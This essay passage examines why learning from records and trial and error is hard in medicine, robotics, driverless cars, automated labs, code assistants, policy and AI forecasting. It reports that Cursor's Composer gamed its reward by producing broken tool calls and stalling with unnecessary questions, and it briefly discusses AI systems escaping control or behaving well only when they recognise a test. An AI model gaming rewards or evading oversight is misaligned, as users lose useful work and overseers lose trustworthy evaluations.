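*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines another system that recommends fluids and vasopressors. When the system was evaluated by weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients, its advice scored higher overall than the doctors' decisions. But the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case where doctors were most likely to want help, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems,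 and the estimates for these cases tended to favour the doctors' decisions.

Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 physicians up to six complex written cases each. A panel of five experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have been optimal 31.8 percent of the time, yet physicians who saw that recommendation reached 56.3 percent. When the advice was bad, they often chose a slightly different dose that was better. The improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, and no real patients took part. Still, the results suggest that a policy's score on old records may not predict what happens when doctors use it.

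### Where records are enough

Offline learning works much better when a computer made the original choices at random. Suppose a news site shows each of a million visitors one of ten headlines, chosen at random, and records who clicks. Any new rule for matching headlines to readers will agree with the random choice for about 100,000 visitors. Because the choice had nothing to do with the reader, it introduces no confounding, and its exact probability is known. The same records can test thousands of rules.

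Researchers call a problem like this, with one decision per case, a contextual bandit. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, calls contextual bandits a "mature" technique and lists commercial uses of RL such as Microsoft's Personalizer service and Google's recommendation systems. But choosing headlines at random is itself an experiment, which the site could run because a dull headline does very little harm. A hospital can't choose doses at random just to get better records.

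Even with a short horizon, records need good coverage of the possible treatments. Rhee's stroke patients each faced only two treatment decisions, but doctors chose the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest. Under importance weighting, the 44,894 records had an effective sample size of only about 94 patients. Frequent outcomes help more than a short horizon does. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where blood sugar could supply a reward at every step, so an analyst would not have to judge a long series of decisions by a single result at the end.

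Records with broad coverage can make even long tasks learnable, as they did when Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings. Players can try almost anything in the game without lasting harm, and the screen shows most of the information they use to make choices. The researchers could also test the finished policy in the real game.

For medicine, Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to what doctors already do. If a new policy changes only one of 15 decisions, and half of the doctors already made that decision the new way, 8,500 of 17,000 records match the new policy on all 15 decisions. Records can then help identify the best treatment doctors already use, if confounding is controlled, but they can't reveal a better one that no doctor has tried.

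## Learning by acting in the world: robots, cars, laboratories and products

When neither records nor a simulator can show what a new action would do, someone has to try it. Outside medicine this is often acceptable, because a dropped box or a failed chemical mixture harms nobody. But each attempt takes machine time, and often a person has to be nearby.

The number of attempts is simple to estimate:

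attempts per day = machines × working time per machine / (time per attempt + time per reset)

A robot that takes one minute per attempt can make at most 1,440 attempts a day, and only if it runs around the clock, never breaks down and never has to put anything back. If putting objects back takes 30 seconds after each attempt, the maximum falls to 960. If the robot can also run only when a supervisor is present, for eight hours a day, it falls to 320. At that rate, a million attempts would take one robot more than eight years, or a hundred robots about a month.

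Robots have practised simple movements hundreds of thousands of times. In QT-Opt, an early project on picking up objects, they learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At 320 attempts a day, one robot would have needed about five years. Folding a shirt or assembling a box takes minutes rather than seconds, so robots get fewer attempts and have to learn more from each one.

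### Robots that practise on real hardware

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence improved a robot policy with a few hundred real attempts at a time. The policy takes in camera images and a written instruction, and produces arm movements. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the particular task. Practice repeats three steps:

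1. Attempt: the robots try the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. Predict: a second network learns from the labelled attempts to estimate how much longer the robot will need to finish, with a very bad value for attempts that fail.
3. Update: training marks each action as good or bad according to these estimates, and the policy learns from both kinds with the mark as an extra input. When the robot later does the job, the mark is always "positive".

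Suppose the second network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 60 seconds. If ten seconds later it predicts 45 rather than the expected 50, the robot has gained five seconds, and its last actions probably count as good. If the robot instead crumples a sleeve and the prediction rises to 80, it has lost 30 seconds, and those actions count as bad. This turns one human label per attempt into a score for every moment of the attempt, which partly makes up for the small number of attempts.

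In each round of folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in total, without human corrections. An attempt could last at most 200 seconds, so a round took no more than about 17 hours of robot time, plus resets. After two rounds, the robots made 50 percent more successful folds per hour. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with an expert ready to step in. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but twice as many as they originally had after the second.

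Practice on the robots also more than doubled the hourly successes at making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In another experiment, Amin and colleagues tried to correct a single fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time. The learning method mattered a good deal, because two RL methods that are more standard hardly improved on the starting policy when trained on the same data as the final laundry model.

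The company ran these tests itself, on tasks that the robot could already do fairly often. On the easier laundry task, success was near its maximum before practice began, so most of the gain was in speed. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little and rely on random variation in the policy and on human help to find new solutions. A robot that never succeeded at a task would have no successes to learn from, like a language model that fails every attempt at a problem.

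People also judged the attempts, corrected mistakes and reset the scene. A fleet of 300 robots could make 300 attempts in a few minutes, but people would still have to judge 300 results and reset 300 scenes. Larger fleets will therefore save much more time once robots can do these jobs too. Mistakes do little harm here, since the worst outcomes listed for the espresso test are spilled coffee and a dropped filter holder.

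### The miles needed to prove a car safe

A car's mistakes can kill people. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

The calculation, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises, starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumes that the test cars cause no deaths at all. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The test should be long enough that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death:

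e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to cover the distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are more common, so testing their rate takes far less driving. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for 2013, and at that rate 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

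When RAND published its figure, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016). By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the distance RAND asked for, but it doesn't answer RAND's question because Waymo's comparison with human drivers groups deaths with serious injuries. At the national average rate, 270 million miles would involve about three deaths, so one death more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. The national average also includes motorways and country roads, which are a poor comparison for city streets.

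The evidence on less severe crashes is much better. The table gives Waymo's figures for its first 170.7 million driverless miles, up to December 2025. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.90 | 0.71 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.63 | 0.28 | −83% |
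| Serious injury or death | 0.22 | 0.02 | −92% |

Over that distance, human drivers would have been in about 38 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars were in about three. When the miles up to June 2026 are included, the reduction is 95 percent.

Waymo benefits from favorable numbers, but it publishes the underlying data and uses methods that have passed peer review. The figures for human drivers come from the same cities, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 percent. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results are therefore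 strong evidence only about those roads.

They also combine many versions of the software. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles by version would make the comparisons less reliable. Its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so a version used for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about four serious crashes and cause 0.2 deaths over that distance. So if the software keeps changing, no version will drive enough miles for Waymo to measure its death rate, and the company has to infer its safety from earlier versions and other tests.

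Developers also find out what to fix by running cars on real roads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at each other through the night, annoying the neighbours. Each car was presumably following a sensible rule to honk at vehicles that came too close, and the problem appeared only when many of them shared a small space. The engineers could then correct it. Better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions, where new problems appear, and it took about two decades of development to reach the current level.

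People need much less practice. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of experience as practice. The essay doesn't show how it calculated this estimate. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless miles come to about 11 million hours, or a little over a hundred times the waking hours of a 16-year-old. Including other recordings and test drives would raise that number. The comparison is also a little unfair because the cars have a far better crash record than the average human driver, let alone a beginner.

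### A laboratory run by a language model

Biologists can make a protein without growing living cells by mixing DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-open cells) and chemicals. The method is useful for quick tests, but finding a cheap mixture is hard because the ingredients affect one another. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-5 find a cheap mixture using Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory.

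GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 mixtures in four copies. A program checked that the laboratory could carry out the design, and machines filled the wells and usually left them for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield from its brightness. GPT-5 read the results, noted possible explanations and designed the next round. Like AlphaEvolve, the system searched for a good answer to a single problem.

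In six rounds over six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, with a 27 percent higher yield. Errors wasted little more than materials. Only two of 480 plates had a fundamental design flaw, including one in which every well contained only two sugars.

GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the gain. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different yields, and Ginkgo's staff had to change the stock solutions so the machines could measure them more precisely. After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but because these changes were made together, nobody can tell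 how much each contributed.

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the previous record's cost, and the new set-up used smaller, fixed amounts of both in every reaction. The published prices imply that, at the same yield, this change alone would have cut the cost to roughly $560 a gram and accounted for about half of the total saving. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that kept the yield up with less lysate and DNA, and it reduced the cost of the other ingredients by 57 percent per gram.

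The wells were also an imperfect substitute for the small tubes to which the record applies, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, while another produced the same 3.04 in tubes and 0.72 in the plates. The brightest well therefore did not reliably identify the best mixture for tubes, so the team had to retest promising mixtures in tubes by hand.

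OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced enough of six to be visible in a standard test. The comparison with the previous record uses the other laboratory's published figures instead of a side-by-side test. OpenAI and Ginkgo both profit from interest in this kind of system, so a repeat by an outside laboratory would be valuable.

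The reactions took up little of the six months. Even if each round's plates had gone through the incubators in five successive batches, waiting for the reactions would account for only 25 days. The rest of the time went on tasks like preparing materials, ordering new chemicals and improving the procedure. Automation could shorten much of this work, and the last three rounds took only two months. If an experiment depended on a biological process that takes a year, automation could save a much smaller share of the total time.

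### Software that learns from its users

A software company with many users can collect feedback far faster than a laboratory can. Cursor makes a program for writing code, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Cursor says that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company releases a new version, turns users' acceptances and rejections of its suggestions into rewards, and uses those rewards to train the next version. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

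Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises the reward will stay silent below that level. The developer can raise the threshold by increasing the penalty.

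Cursor reports that the trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but it is different from learning to write better code.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, and says it can release an improved version as often as every five hours. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. A company with enough users can measure differences this small within hours, but 300 robot attempts would be too few to detect them.

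Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. According to the same summary, it sometimes avoided negative rewards by producing broken tool calls (faulty instructions to other programs), and it learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Learning from real users avoids the mismatch between simulated and real people, but users' reactions still only partly show what they want.

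An acceptance click is an especially narrow measure. GitHub at first trained Copilot, a similar coding assistant, to maximise its acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is almost sure to be accepted but saves the programmer one keystroke. GitHub therefore also began to count how many suggested characters stayed in the code, which excludes text that the programmer accepts and then deletes.

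Even code that programmers keep may be bad. A programmer can accept a suggestion with a security flaw and not learn of it until someone exploits it months later. Code can also work well today but be hard for the next programmer to change. Neither fault affects a reward that the company collects within a few hours. The company could catch more of these faults by waiting longer, but it would lose the speed that makes this kind of learning attractive.

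### Why more machines are not always enough

The table compares the four cases. The robot figure assumes that attempts last the full 200 seconds, with no pauses or resets.

| Setting | Volume per day | Time to reach a million | Wait for the result | Usual cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four robots folding T-shirts | Up to about 1,700 attempts | 19 months | About 3 minutes | A badly folded shirt |
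| GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory | About 200 mixtures | 14 years | About a day | Wasted materials |
| Waymo's cars | About 570,000 miles | Less than 2 days | None for a crash | From a dent to a death |
| Cursor Tab | 400 million requests | Less than 4 minutes | Usually seconds | A distraction or a bug |

Driving produces more data than most tasks, but nearly all of the miles are uneventful. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash in 57 million miles, or roughly one every three months at the rate they now drive. As the cars improve, engineers have to wait longer for each new failure to learn from, just as a system that succeeds in 99.9 percent of its attempts gets little information from each one. Minor crashes are more frequent, and a simulator can produce any number of crashes, but minor and simulated crashes may not have the same causes as fatal ones.

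Driving more cars would reveal rare failures sooner, but it would also cause more of them. If a fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, a 275-million-mile test would involve three deaths on average, or six if the fleet were twice as dangerous. Some of the victims could be pedestrians who never agreed to take part. By contrast, a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, so Cursor can tolerate mistakes from an unproven version.

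RAND points out that putting driverless cars on the road earlier, despite the risk, might help them improve faster and so save more lives overall. But it also warns that the public reaction to an early crash could stop the whole industry. The people endangered by the early cars are also not the same people who would benefit later. Second Thoughts quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect societies to limit experiments on people for such reasons.

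Companies deal with the risk by giving a system more freedom in stages. In posts from the summer of 2026, Waymo describes driving a new car model with a specialist on board, then carrying only employees with no specialist, and then opening the service to the public. In Houston, it accepted its first invited riders in February and anyone with the app in August. In Dallas, its cars had yet to begin driverless tests on freeways, the last step before carrying passengers on them.

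Software goes through similar stages much faster. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for one Copilot feature. It tests them on prepared cases, has its own engineers use them, and then tries the most promising on a small share of real requests. GitHub can withdraw a model that does badly, and such a model usually does no more harm than wasting some time. Driverless cars have to spend long enough in each stage to reveal rarer and more serious problems. A larger fleet would shorten the stages, but Waymo would still have to finish one before it could safely begin the next.

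## Domains where the needed data cannot be generated

Waymo's testing stages are slow, but each one eventually produces results its engineers can learn from. In some domains, no developer can produce enough results, however many machines it buys. Outcomes may take years to appear, or there may be few independent cases. A single failed trial may be unacceptable. People may react to a prediction in ways that change the outcome, or there may be no outcome that could settle the question. A method that overcomes one of these five obstacles often doesn't help with another.

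### Outcomes that take years

Many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to think of, as Wei points out with the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, randomly assigned 48,835 women either to eat less fat or to eat as usual, and followed them for an average of about eight years. The women on the low-fat diet had 9 percent fewer breast cancers, a difference that could have been due to chance. A system learning from this trial would have had an inconclusive result on one diet, and would have had to wait another eight years to learn whether its next suggestion was better.

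Feedback on education can take even longer. In the 1960s, the Perry Preschool Project in Michigan gave two years of good preschool to some of a group of 123 poor children, and researchers were still comparing those who attended with those who didn't at age 40. Those who had attended earned more and had fewer arrests. But the comparison children had mostly stayed at home, whereas today many would go to another preschool, so the results are only partly relevant to the choice parents face now.

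### Substitute outcomes and the CAST trial

The usual way to shorten the wait is to measure a substitute outcome that appears sooner and seems to predict the one that matters. Researchers running a drug trial can measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, and a school can look at test scores instead of adult earnings.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a drug can correct a warning sign of death and still make death more likely. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Patients first took a drug, and those whose extra beats it suppressed were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results for two of the drugs, encainide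 and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

The drugs had worked in every one of these patients by the substitute measure, the suppression of extra heartbeats. Extra beats predict death in untreated patients partly because they are a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them doesn't repair the damage, and the drugs apparently caused fatal heart rhythms. A system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and data from a million more patients would only have reinforced that policy.

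In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for substitutes. Once a patient's substitute outcome is known, knowing which treatment they received should not help predict the real outcome. The substitute used in CAST clearly fails this test. Some substitutes do much better, such as the amount of HIV in the blood, which lets researchers test HIV drugs without waiting to see who develops AIDS. But researchers have to observe the real outcome to learn whether a substitute is reliable, and a new treatment may affect patients in a way that older ones did not. Using trial and error to improve a substitute outcome adds to the risk, as it does with any flawed reward.

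### Few independent cases

Suppose one strategy for handling a crisis works 60 percent of the time and another works 50 percent of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of cases needed for each strategy is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Comparing 60 percent with 50 percent requires about 385 cases per strategy, or 770 in total.

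Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia's database for the International Monetary Fund lists 151 systemic banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2017, about three a year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to observe enough crises if governments used each strategy in half of them.

| Success rates | Cases per strategy | Years of banking crises |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 11 |
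| 70% and 50% | 91 | 58 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 245 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 | 993 |

A very good strategy could therefore be confirmed within about a decade, but confirming a moderate improvement would take longer than a lifetime. Wars are rarer, with the Correlates of War project listing 95 between states from 1816 to 2007. At that rate, 770 wars would take more than 1,500 years. Only four widely recognised influenza pandemics have occurred since 1918.

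These figures are also optimistic, because they treat every case as independent. Banking crises tend to come in waves. If the outcomes of m cases have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Suppose 25 countries have a banking crisis in the same year, and their recoveries have a correlation of 0.5 because all of them depend on the world economy. They count as about two independent cases. Adding another 75 countries to the same wave would still leave the number at about two.

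### Problems that allow no failed trial

Nobody can find the best nuclear deterrence policy by trying several and comparing how often each leads to nuclear war. The available evidence is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the method that RAND used for driverless cars, 81 years without an attack rule out only annual risks above 3.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The record is therefore compatible with an annual risk of 3.7 percent, which would mean an 84 percent chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years, and with an annual risk of 0.1 percent, which would mean a chance of about 5 percent.

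Near misses add some information, but people can interpret them in opposite ways. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. This could mean that the safeguards worked, or that they depended on who was on duty that night.

When even one failure of a system would be unacceptable, engineers test its parts and calculate how often they would fail together. If a power station loses its grid connection during 1 in 100 storms, and its backup generators fail to start 1 time in 1,000, both should fail in 1 storm out of 100,000, provided the failures are independent. They were not independent at Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Testing each part separately would not have revealed that one event could disable both.

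Losing control of an AI system, so that nobody can correct it or shut it down, raises similar problems. Developers can safely learn a lot from weaker systems and from attempts to escape a sealed test environment. But they most need to know what a system would do if it had a real chance to escape their control, and they can't run that trial and start again if it escapes. A more capable system may behave differently from the ones they tested, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Small failures are useful warnings, but developers who fix every failure they find in testing still don't know how many other kinds the tests could not produce.

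### Systems that react to predictions

People change their plans in response to forecasts. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described the consequences for policy in what is now called the Lucas critique. For years, higher inflation had tended to go with lower unemployment. An algorithm trained on that record would have recommended accepting more inflation to create jobs. However, part of the effect depended on inflation being unexpected. Firms hired more people when prices rose faster than wages, but once workers expected inflation, they demanded higher wages in advance. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

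More records from the old policy would not have helped predict the effects of a new one, because people had different expectations under the old policy. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and know, which a new policy would be less likely to change. This is sensible, but an economist who misjudges people's aims will still make wrong predictions.

Predictions can have this effect even if nobody uses them to make policy. Suppose a navigation app predicts how many minutes a road will take, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the real time is 90 minus half the predicted time, a prediction of 40 minutes leads to a real time of 70. The developers retrain the app, which now predicts 70, and the real time falls to 55. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 60 and is correct. But suppose drivers react more strongly, so that the real time is 132 minus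 1.2 times the prediction. A prediction of 40 then leads to a real time of 84, and the next two rounds of retraining lead to real times of about 31 and 95, so the app's error grows each time it is trained on new data.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in a 2020 paper. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions. But a stable model can still do harm. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate to compensate, the higher payments make a default more likely. The bank's data will then confirm its prediction, much as the typhoid doctor's patients confirmed his.

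Financial markets react fastest to forecasts because traders profit by acting on them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on markets, since some of his customers trade on them. If a model finds that some kinds of shares are too cheap, its users will buy them until the pattern disappears.

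### Questions that no outcome settles

Some questions would remain open even if researchers could wait forever and repeat every trial. Suppose a government can either extend the lives of 1,000 old people by a year each or save one child who would live another 70 years. Trials can show how many years each programme adds, but not whether a year matters more to a child than to an old person, or how much more. People who agree on every fact about the programmes can therefore still disagree about which to choose.

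Where the needed data cannot be generated, developers can train a model on people's judgments, but the model will reproduce those people's mistakes. In 1700, many educated people would have approved of slavery, and a model trained on their ratings would have learned to rate it favorably too.

Trial-and-error learning is still partly possible in ethics and philosophy. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a reader can notice when someone's views contradict each other. Many moral disagreements also depend partly on facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime. But neither field has an equivalent of the final score in a game of Go to show whether an answer is correct, and philosophers disagree about whether correct answers exist.

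### Training on events that have already happened

A language model can be trained to forecast world events without its bad forecasts harming anyone, and seemingly without a long wait for results. The model should know nothing about events after its training data ends, so a developer can ask it to predict last year's elections and score the answer immediately.

The standard score is the Brier score. If a model gives an event a probability of p, its penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A model that always says 50 percent gets 0.25, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

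q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so the model does best by giving its honest estimate.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model in this way on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and about 100,000 more generated by a program. They gave the model news headlines from before a chosen date, and it produced a probability. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

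| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven answers | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation, bets based on the trained model's forecasts earned $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market's probability was close to 50 percent. The simulation assumes the bets don't move market prices, which is reasonable for single shares but not for a large fund.

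Turtel and colleagues had to change GRPO, the usual training algorithm, because it encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and half the forecasts in a group say 85 percent while the other half say 95. If the event happens, the higher forecasts score 0.02 more than the lower ones. If it doesn't, they score 0.18 less. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, so the two forecasts score the same on average, as they should, because both are off by the same amount. But GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which makes the two gaps equal. The higher forecasts score better nine times as often, so training pushes the model towards 95 percent and beyond.

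With standard GRPO, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent without the division. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.

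### Leaks from the future

Past events are useful practice for forecasting only if the model doesn't know how they turned out, which can be hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways information about the outcome can reach the model.

The choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose somebody in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. Given that the answer is already available, the model can deduce that it is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimate that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set and 10 percent in another needed no forecasting.

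Search engines also leak later information, even when the user restricts them to older pages. Websites change without updating their dates, and search rankings reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently shows results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with Covid-19. A model's training data may also extend past its official end date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, because models can't reliably date their own knowledge.

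Leaked answers do more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns to look for them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles. More than 40 percent of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster. Several rounds of filtering left about 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions, and training on those made a small model competitive with much larger ones.

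Training also leaks information about outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned what happened. Even on a single pass, the model learns about earlier events that help it predict later ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that training in date order therefore teaches a model to forecast only a short way ahead.

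### Many questions about one event

The news provides an almost unlimited supply of questions, but many of them have the same causes. In September 2024, a forecaster might have answered hundreds of questions about American policy in 2025, many of which depended on the presidential election. If a reckless forecaster assumed that one candidate would win and was right, it would score better on many of these questions than a careful forecaster that allowed for either winner. Trial and error would then reward recklessness, and adding more questions from the same year would not correct the mistake. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters from several starting dates, but each new date needs a new stretch of history.

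Ye and colleagues tried to get more training data from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates before the outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts. On a version of the Brier score for questions with several answers, where guessing scores 0.771, the trained model improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Training with only one date per event gave 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But they added no new outcomes, and the trained model still did worse than the betting market.

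*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search for information while it trained on questions 7 to 90 days from their answers. The trained model scored 0.254, where lower is better, and narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was already nearly certain, but market prices still scored 0.189. When the models could see those prices, none reliably improved on them.

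Developers can prevent many of these leaks by using questions that nobody can answer yet. *FutureWorld*, a system from April 2026, trains models on a continuous stream of new questions and uses the real outcomes as rewards, so training has to wait for those outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the training questions had no answers until after the training, so an AI grader scored the forecasts against rubrics instead of outcomes. Many of these questions concerned events only three to seven days away.

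### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

In February 2026, the forecasting competition website Metaculus said that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). On 5 September, an AI system won the website's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

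Other results support the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. But Paleka and colleagues note that a model can do well on ForecastBench by looking up what human forecasters have said, which may have helped some of these systems. Betting for profit is a harder test, because it requires beating the crowd. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but with so many people betting, somebody was likely to do extremely well.

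The cup was open to anyone, so the entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Still, the win makes it hard to argue that politics and economics are too irregular for anyone to learn to predict them a few months ahead.

It is much weaker evidence about trial and error on past events. The leading forecasting systems are mostly general language models with added instructions, data and research tools. Their developers do use past events to improve them. They can give a system old information, check its forecasts, change the instructions and try again as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. But nobody has measured how much of the systems' success comes from this and how much from better language models.

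### Rare and distant events

The cup's questions were all answered within four months, and scores on such short questions may not reveal poor judgement about rare events. Suppose 100 independent disasters each have a 1 percent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly gives each a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the disasters happens, and the less accurate forecaster then gets the better score.

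Averaging scores across events can also hide skill at predicting rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50 percent chance and the other half have a 5 percent chance, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is somewhat better on the 50 percent events scores about 0.1 and wins. Training a system on the average score would also do little to improve its forecasts of rare events.

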